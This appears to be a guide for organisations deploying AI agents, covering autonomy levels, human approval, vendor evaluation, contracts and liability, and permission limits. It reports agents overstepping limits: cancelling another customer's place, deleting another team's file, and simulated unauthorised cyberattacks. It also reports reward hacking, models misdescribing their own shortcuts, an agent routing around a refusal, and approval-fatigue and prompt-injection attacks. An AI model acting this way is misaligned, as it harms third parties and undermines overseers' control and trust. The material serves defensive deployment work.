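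Nobody had attacked the assistant that was asked to book a gym class, and nothing it read contained hidden instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few tasks seem less risky than booking a gym class, so a person following that advice could easily have made the same request. The harm came from one action within the task, so deployers should assign levels of autonomy to actions rather than whole tasks.

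Cancelling another customer's place affects someone who has not agreed to it, and the assistant could not undo the cancellation. For both reasons, the assistant should at least have needed approval, and a company's agent should not be able to do this at all. The directorate also recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when it deals with outside services or other users. That could have stopped the cancellation, provided the reviewer could clearly see from the request that another customer would lose their place.

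Andrew had asked only whether a move was possible, but the assistant tried the move to find out. An agent answering a question should be able to look things up but not change anything. Deployers should also test whether an agent can reverse each action before treating that action as reversible, since the assistant in this case could remove a customer but not add one.

### How much human approval catches

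An approval step works only if the person notices a bad request, and people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

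Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. The classifier missed 11% of the commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The results are a good reason to stop asking people to approve every routine command, but they don't show that approval is useless for a few serious actions.

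In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.

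Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked them about an action beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They still felt about as much in control as the other participants.

The simulation involved no real money, and some people may have welcomed the extra help. Most, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the group with standing rules, rather than at random. Even so, the study illustrates a weakness of "ask", which postpones the decision until someone is busy. An organisation should decide on as many actions as it can in advance, either allowing them within limits or forbidding them.

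Poorly written requests make approval harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not tell them enough. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

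*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear description of an action sometimes lacks the information a reviewer needs to judge it. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier seems harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent copied staff salaries into it an hour earlier.

### Fewer and better requests

Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that, because reviewers tire, safety was highest when the system sent them only some of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who sees all 500 might catch one of the ten. If software forwards only the 50 riskiest, including eight of the harmful ones, a less tired reviewer might catch four. Attackers can also exploit fatigue by causing an agent to send many harmless approval requests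 before a harmful one, so software should limit how many requests an agent can make per hour.

The six agencies say a person should approve actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, and should review any request to delete logs. Deployers should also require approval for actions that create a new commitment, such as signing a contract, and for actions that affect someone outside the organisation who has not agreed to them.

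An approval request should say in plain words what the action will do, including the recipient or amount, what the agent read before proposing it, and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests stronger warnings or a further confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The reviewer should therefore be able to reject either the method or the goal, and rejecting the goal should end the task.

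Reviewers can also do more than approve or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service in which a person can change the details of a proposed action or add missing information before it runs. Other systems show people a plan before the work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A severe action within an approved plan should still need separate approval, because the agent may depart from the plan.

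### Signs that approval has become a formality

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several warning signs that managers can measure:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Complicated requests take no longer to review than simple ones.
- Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less often.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

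Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, reviewers may disagree with the agent less often because it has improved. Planted errors give clearer evidence. A manager occasionally inserts requests that a careful reviewer should reject, makes sure they can't run, and counts how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 15%, the company should assume that approval prevents about 15% of the loss. In the earlier example without a cap, that would only reduce the monthly loss from £10,000 to £8,500.

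Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation to other work or retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors. They also recommend letting people review related actions in a batch, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. A sales manager with a monthly target, for instance, is a poor choice to approve the discounts an agent offers.

Measuring reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the data to judge individual employees. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also simply wait before clicking. The company will learn more if it uses the data to reduce the number of requests and tells staff that it won't use the data in appraisals.

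Requiring fewer approvals does not always weaken oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often.

### When to widen or withdraw autonomy

Some organisations appear to be reconsidering how much freedom they give agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In it, 56% of respondents said they let certain changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents. In any case, a deployer should use its own records to decide, for each kind of action, whether a person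 must approve it.

| Evidence | Give more autonomy if | Take autonomy away if |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | Staff have checked enough actions of this kind to show an acceptable rate | The agent causes a harm that the threat model missed |
| Reversal | Staff have undone the action in practice, and in time | An attempt to undo it fails |
| Reviewers | They catch most planted errors and rarely need to correct real requests | They miss most planted errors |
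| Losses | The expected loss is affordable even at the higher attack rate | Actual losses or hostile messages exceed the estimate |
| The system | The model, tools and data are the same as during the checks | Any of them changes before staff have repeated the checks |

The number of actions staff must check depends on how much harm an error could do. If they check 300 actions and find no harmful errors, the rule of three puts the rate of such errors below about 1%, which may be good enough for delivery dates. If the retailer could accept only one harmful error in 10,000 actions, staff would need to check about 30,000 without finding one. Few companies will check that many, so such actions should keep their approval step or have a limit that reduces the harm each error can do.

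An agent's autonomy should be quicker to withdraw than to grant. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval when its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A deployer can set similar triggers and let any employee on duty reduce an agent's autonomy, but allow only the person who owns the risk to increase it.

The organisation also needs people who can take over from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI, which also helps them stay able to judge the agent's work. If nobody at the retailer has handled a refund by hand for a year, customers will face long delays when the company has to switch the agent off.

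## Vendor due diligence, contracts and liability

ForHumanity (2026), a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, notes in its procurement guidance that most organisations buy systems like these instead of building them. The buyer then depends on the vendor for facts it needs for its threat model, such as what the agent can read and which model it runs on. ForHumanity also warns that these systems can change in real time, so the buyer has to keep asking for these facts after signing the contract.

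### Two vendors in one product

Many products run on another company's model. The online retailer, for example, might buy its support agent from a small software company that rents the model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The software company controls the agent's tools, permissions and logs, while the model developer controls the refusal training, its own classifiers and when it retires a model. The retailer should get answers about both companies, though it will probably have a contract with only one.

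The model developer's answers are mostly in public documents, such as its system card and terms of service. The software company has to explain what it has changed. If it has fine-tuned the model, the retailer should ask for refusal rates from before and after.

The retailer should also ask what happens if the model becomes unavailable. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, any product that relied on it needed another model immediately. A vendor that has chosen and tested a replacement can also provide that model's attack success rates. Otherwise, the vendor may switch to whatever model is available, and the retailer will be running an agent that nobody has assessed.

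An agent may also include components from other suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise buyers of agents to consult American guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. For an agent, the list should include models, tools and connectors, with their versions. The agencies warn that some agents load new packages while running, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. A buyer should therefore ask whether the agent can add components not on the list.

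### What to ask

The questions below work for both companies. The last column gives answers that should end the conversation unless the vendor changes them.

| Subject | Question | Evidence that counts | Answer that should end the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model and version handles our requests, and which one takes over if it is blocked or unavailable? | Names and versions in the contract | "A leading model", with no name |
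| Attack rates | How often do adaptive attackers succeed in a setting like ours, after one attempt and after many? | A dated report that describes the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts | "Our product stops prompt injection" |
| Permissions | What can the agent read, change and send on the first day? | A list that the buyer can check in a trial account | The agent needs full access, and nobody can narrow it |
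| Data | How long do you keep our prompts, files and results, and does anyone train on them? | Periods and limits in the contract | The vendor trains on customers' data and offers no way to refuse |
| Subcontractors | Which other companies receive our data or supply parts of the product? | A current list with locations, and a software bill of materials | The vendor won't name them |
| Logs | Can we export a record of what the agent read, wrote and did? | A sample export from a trial account | Only the vendor's staff can see the logs |
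| Changes | How much notice will we get of a new model, tool or safeguard? | A notice period, and time on the old version to repeat tests | The vendor changes models whenever it likes, without notice |
| Incidents | Whom do we call at night, and how soon will you tell us about an incident? | A contact who answers a test call, and a deadline in the contract | A web form |
| Exit | How do we get our data back, and when do you delete your copy? | A trial export and a deletion date | The vendor keeps the data indefinitely |

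David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces it. A salesperson may have exaggerated, so it is fair to ask an engineer how the product reduces the risk before rejecting it. A good answer might be that the product labels outside text, screens it with a classifier and limits the agent's tools, and that attackers still succeeded in 3 of 40 scenarios. A vendor who gives this answer has measured the product's failures, so the buyer can plan for them.

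Buyers have good reason to press vendors about what their products log. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of one, and a product that records only completed actions would miss them. Full logs also contain customers' messages, so the buyer may prefer to keep the logs in its own storage, where it decides who reads them and when to delete them.

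### Ranking the evidence

Marketing claims are the weakest evidence. A claim such as "99.9% secure" means nothing until the vendor explains what it counted. The vendor's own tests are stronger evidence if it explains the method, but the vendor chose the attacks and had a reason to prefer easy ones. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

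System cards also come from the company that made the model. They rank somewhat higher because rivals and researchers read them and can object, and because the better ones include embarrassing results, such as the 90.93% attack success rate that Anthropic published for Opus 5. But a card describes the model without the buyer's product around it, and it may change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, so a buyer that relies on a figure from it should keep a dated copy.

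Outside evaluation comes next, provided the evaluator explains what it did. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, proposes that a report should let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. A certificate that doesn't describe the method allows neither, so a detailed system card is worth more.

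The buyer's own tests rank highest as evidence because only those tests use the buyer's tools, data and permissions. But they are usually small, so the buyer also needs the larger published tests to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

### Gray Swan's tracker

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public safety data comes from developers' own evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, gives buyers another source. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, though not every model has a result on every benchmark.

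One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that only appears to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a file store shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models, with figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

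| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are too large for a buyer to ignore. If 50 of a company's tasks each month offered a similar shortcut, a model with the lowest rate would take it about once every two and a half months, and a model with the highest about 31 times a month. Rates also vary widely among models from the same developer, with Google DeepMind's three models in the table ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. A software vendor that switched its product from one of these models to another without telling the buyer could greatly change how often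 the product cheats, which is a good reason to name the exact model in the contract.

Small differences in score mean much less, because cheating, like successful attacks, can cluster in a few scenarios, and one of them may resemble the buyer's work. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but it prevents buyers from checking how closely the scenarios match their own work. The benchmark also can't show how a model behaves inside a particular product, where permissions may rule out a shortcut or an unclear instruction may encourage one.

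A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to attack, so the buyer needs Gray Swan's separate results for prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a public competition in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The choice of model matters here too, since the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked.

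Other evaluators have found problems that a single cheating score would not show. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, with its cyber classifiers turned off. The model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. An upgrade can therefore make one kind of behaviour worse, even when the developer's models do well elsewhere.

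UK AISI has also used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models in the tests took banned shortcuts. When testers asked the models afterwards, they described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore not useful as a vendor's only check.

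### Judging an outside evaluator

Gray Swan is connected to at least one company it ranks, since Anthropic uses its benchmark and attack program. Buyers should know about this connection, though it doesn't discredit the tracker, in which OpenAI's models did best. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but many smaller evaluators don't, so buyers have to ask them about their independence.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a useful standard. It concerns evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The letter asks that they:

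- control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find;
- include several organisations with different expertise, which can say where they disagree;
- publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as privacy and security;
- have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome;
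- get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit if companies followed the letter, but its conditions are still sensible. They don't forbid payment altogether, so a buyer need not dismiss a test just because the vendor paid for it.

Two recent arrangements show how much the terms can differ. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was getting employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

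| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, though METR accepts access and model usage from developers | None, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |
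| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings | Transluce can disclose this too, and will report which requests OpenAI refused |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and they know that evidence was removed only because METR had the right to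 disclose it.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research has six people working for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and it too can publicly explain the limits it works under. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned these limits could prevent a definite finding.

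In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, complained more broadly that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, but for now a finding of "no problem" from an assessor with narrow access is much weaker evidence than the same finding from one with full access.

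Assessors can gain independence by working without the developer, as well as by getting more access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's past assessments as a partnership or as having no company involvement. METR studied several DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' help, so no developer could limit the report, but METR also saw none of the developers' internal records.

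Few of these assessments concern a buyer's everyday risks. Transluce is examining tests for deception and manipulation, and METR's November report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Neither addresses whether the retailer's support agent leaks order details. The retailer can still put the same questions to a small testing firm hired by its software vendor: who chose the scenarios, whether the vendor could stop publication, and what the testers asked for but did not get.

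### What standard terms leave to the buyer

Even good evidence leaves some risk, and the contract determines which company pays if something goes wrong. Standard business terms from the large model developers have generally favoured the developer. They offer the service "as is", with no promise that its answers are correct, and make the customer responsible for checking them. They exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and usually cap the developer's remaining liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Developers revise these terms often, so a buyer should read the version it is about to accept.

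Such a cap may cover only a small fraction of the damage. Suppose the retailer pays $36,000 a year for its support agent, and an attack exposes the records of all 400,000 customers. If notifying and helping each customer costs $5, the bill is $2 million, and a cap of one year's fees covers 1.8% of it. Letting the agent see only one customer's orders at a time would protect the retailer far better than any liability clause it is likely to negotiate.

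An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs when a third party sues. Large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have offered business customers indemnities against claims that the service or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. A customer can lose this protection by switching off filters, altering the output or deliberately asking for a copy of someone's work. The indemnities generally don't cover losses from relying on wrong advice or from an agent deleting the only copy of a file.

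Standard terms often also require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from the customer's use of the service. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity also removes the usual cap on the customer's liability in some cases of misuse. A buyer should look for such exceptions before negotiating the main cap.

### Clauses worth negotiating

A small customer is unlikely to change a large developer's terms, but it may get somewhere with the software company that built the product. These requests are worth the effort:

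- The vendor names the model and gives at least 30 days' notice before replacing it, except for urgent security fixes. If the new model does worse in the buyer's tests, the buyer can leave without a penalty.
- The vendor reports security incidents within a fixed number of hours, early enough for the buyer to meet its own legal deadlines.
- A higher cap applies to leaks of personal data and to actions outside the permissions that the buyer set.
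- The buyer may attack the product in a trial account. The model developer's terms may forbid such tests, so the vendor should confirm in writing that it has the necessary permission.
- After an incident, the vendor preserves its logs and helps to find the cause.
- The vendor passes on any promises it has from the model developer about data retention and training, and checks that its other subcontractors keep to them too.
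- When the contract ends, the vendor returns the data in a common format, deletes its copies and cancels the agent's passwords and access keys.

A high liability cap protects the buyer only if the vendor or its insurer can pay. If a start-up with $300,000 in the bank promises to pay up to $5 million, the buyer should ask for proof of insurance and check that the policy covers AI. Paying a little more for notice of changes and good logs may be wiser than relying on a high cap, because those clauses are useful every month and not only after a disaster.

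### Who answers to the injured person

A contract between a deployer and its vendor does not bind the customer who was harmed. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and according to the chatbot on the airline's website, a passenger could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the opposite policy, and Air Canada refused the claim.

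Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

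The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the ruling doesn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used, but the reasoning would apply equally to a language model. A deployer that wants to avoid such claims can have the agent quote the official policy instead of restating it. It can also honour reasonable promises that the agent makes by mistake, since fighting over a few hundred dollars may cost more than the refund.

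Later American cases show that suppliers can also be sued, with mixed results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused Workday of discriminating through the screening software it supplies to employers. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that the case could continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a wider group. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, and neither released the employers from their own duties.

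In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the claim. Disclaimers can therefore help a defendant, but they are less likely to protect a company when a customer reasonably relied on its website for the price of a product it sells.

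### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. They can't claim for property used only for work or for data used for work.

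If an agent in a photo app deletes a family's pictures, the family may be able to claim the recovery cost from the app's manufacturer. A passenger in Moffatt's position could not use the directive, because losing money on a fare is not one of these kinds of damage. The passenger would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, including companies that sell someone else's product under their own name. A retailer that only uses a support agent is normally not a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it sells a home assistant under its own brand. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable, and courts will have to decide when fine-tuning counts as substantial modification. The maker of a defective component, possibly including a model, can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the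 finished product.

Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person, but they can use one to agree which of them bears the cost. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer that kept no logs of the model version or the agent's actions will find it harder to defend itself.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

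An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A three-year contract signed today will still be running on both dates. A buyer in one of these fields should therefore get the vendor to promise the necessary instructions, logs and cooperation now, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

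The Act would not normally class the retailer's support agent as high-risk, but it still requires that customers be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. European data protection law also applies, and it generally leaves the retailer answerable to its customers when a vendor handles their data for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an organisation's policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. Otherwise, the support, IT and legal departments may each assume that another has read the contract.

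### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the losses a vendor won't, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. Insurers may add such exclusions at renewal, so a policy that covered a company's chatbot last year may not cover it now.

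Older policies can be unclear even without an exclusion. A crime policy may cover money that an employee sends to a fraudster, but an agent is not an employee. A cyber policy may cover losses caused by an intruder who breaks into a network, but leave unclear whether an agent that used its own permissions counts as an intruder. The retailer should describe to its broker two or three failures from its threat model, such as a weekend of false refunds or a leak of orders, and ask for a written answer on whether each is covered.

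Some insurers, including Munich Re and a group at Lloyd's of London, have sold cover specifically for AI that performs badly. Such a policy is worth buying only for losses a company could not comfortably bear. The retailer's worst weekend of false refunds would cost it $8,000, which it can pay itself.

### Comparing two vendors

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two fictional companies, Alder and Brightdesk. Alder discloses which model it uses and has paid an outside firm to run adaptive attacks on its product. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 40 scenarios. Alder caps its liability at only a year's fees and is vague about its subcontractors. Brightdesk reports that its product blocked 99.8% of known attacks in its own tests. It deletes data after 30 days, answers the phone at night, accepts liability up to $500,000 and is insured for that amount. But it reserves the right to change models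 without notice.

The retailer scores each answer from 0 (unacceptable) to 3 (strong evidence or a firm promise in the contract), then multiplies the score by a weight.

| Subject | Weight | Alder | Brightdesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Attack rates | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Data and subcontractors | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Logs | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Notice of changes | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Incident contact | 2 | 1 | 3 |
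| Exit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Liability and insurance | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted total, out of 51 | | 35 | 34 |

Alder's 6 failures in 40 scenarios look worse than Brightdesk's 99.8%, but Alder gets the higher score because an outsider measured its result with adaptive attacks. The two totals are nearly equal, but Brightdesk's zero for notice of model changes matters more. However well Brightdesk does elsewhere, the retailer can't rely on its tests if the model may change the following week. The retailer tells Brightdesk that it won't sign without a notice period. Brightdesk agrees to 30 days, which raises its score for that subject to 3 and its total to 40.

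The new lead depends on the weights. If the retailer doubled the weight for attack rates, Alder would win by 44 to 43. A company whose agent could read every customer's records should probably use the doubled weight. The retailer's own software already limits the agent to one customer's orders and small refunds, so it keeps the original weights and prefers Brightdesk. It still has no good figure for how well Brightdesk's product resists an attacker who adapts, so it makes the purchase conditional on testing this in a trial account.

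## Limiting what the model can reach and do

Whichever vendor the retailer chooses, it still has to limit what a deceived agent can do. A good starting point is the rule David C quotes, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

When an agent reads text by several people, it should keep only the permissions that all of them have. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's email. The manager can approve payments but the supplier can't, so the assistant should lose permission to approve payments when it opens the email. It shouldn't regain that permission until a new session begins, because the supplier's words stay in the text the model works from.

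Applying the rule strictly would prevent a lot of ordinary work. The supplier has no right to see the manager's calendar, so the assistant couldn't use it to suggest a meeting time. Deployers can make some of this work possible again by letting one model read outside text and a different model or program act on it, but they first need a reliable way to give each agent its own permissions.

### Identity and credentials

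The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should list approved agents in a registry, refuse access to unlisted agents, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. If five agents share one password instead, the records don't show which of them deleted a file, and cancelling the password stops all five.

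An agent's credentials, meaning the keys or passwords that prove its identity, should expire when the job is finished. Someone who finds a permanent key in an old log may be able to use it for years, whereas a key that lasts 15 minutes will almost certainly have expired by the time it is found. Short-lived keys give less protection against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the agent can use its key until it expires. The software around the model should hold the credentials and attach them to requests, so that the model never has a password to disclose.

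An agent that works for a particular person should use that person's permissions. Connecting it through a service account, which belongs to a program, is often easier, but that account may have access to everyone's data. If a company's HR assistant can read every salary, an employee who deceives it may learn a colleague's pay. The HR system would block this if the assistant used the employee's own permissions.

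An agent should often have less access than the person it works for. A finance director can approve payments, but an agent that prepares the director's slides doesn't need to. Software should therefore allow an action only if both the person's permissions and the agent's task cover it. An agent that runs overnight without a user needs its own account, limited to its task.

A system should check every request it receives, including which agent is asking, for whom and about which record. Otherwise, an agent that started work in the morning could still be using an employee's access in the afternoon, after the employee has moved to another department. The agencies recommend a central service that approves or refuses each request. If that service fails, the agents have to stop, so it needs a backup.

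Agents that hand work to other agents can also hand over permissions. The agencies want every such grant to be recorded and to expire at a set time, and they would bar agents from changing their own privileges. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on delegation with AgentDojo, a benchmark that adds prompt injections to 97 simulated tasks in office work, team messaging, banking and travel. Enforcing the limits outside the model reduced task completion in interactive use by 8.6 percentage points.

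### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only chosen files and network connections. A coding agent in a sandbox can work on a copy of a project without a password for the live server. If the agent deletes everything, the company loses only the copy. The agent that deleted a television season in October had access to the live server, and a sandbox would have blocked that access.

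A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing what it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still send stolen data in a plausible message. Deployers therefore have to limit both the data that enters the sandbox and the actions available inside it.

The simplest restriction on outgoing traffic is a list of addresses the agent may contact, with everything else blocked. A payroll agent, for example, might need only the payroll system and the bank. Data can still leak through an approved address if strangers can read what arrives there, as on a public file-sharing site.

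Agents that browse the web need more freedom. The Frontier Model Forum describes link checks that stop an agent from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed, since an address can carry private data to an attacker. These checks also block private links that the user wanted the agent to open. Some products have a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials and so can't look anything up in the user's accounts.

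### Tools from other suppliers

A compromised tool can do damage directly, because the agent runs its code, or deliver a prompt injection, because the model reads the text it returns. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend a standard description format that avoids such language.

Deployers should keep a list of approved tool versions. Before adding a new version, someone should read its description, compare its permissions with the old version's, and test it in a sandbox with invented data. The agent should not be able to install anything that isn't on the list. This review will sometimes delay a useful update, so urgent security fixes need a faster route.

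Some developers offer directories of vetted tools, which save small organisations a lot of work. Customers still have to check how the tools work together. Text from an approved tool also remains untrusted, because even a sound search tool can return a hostile web page.

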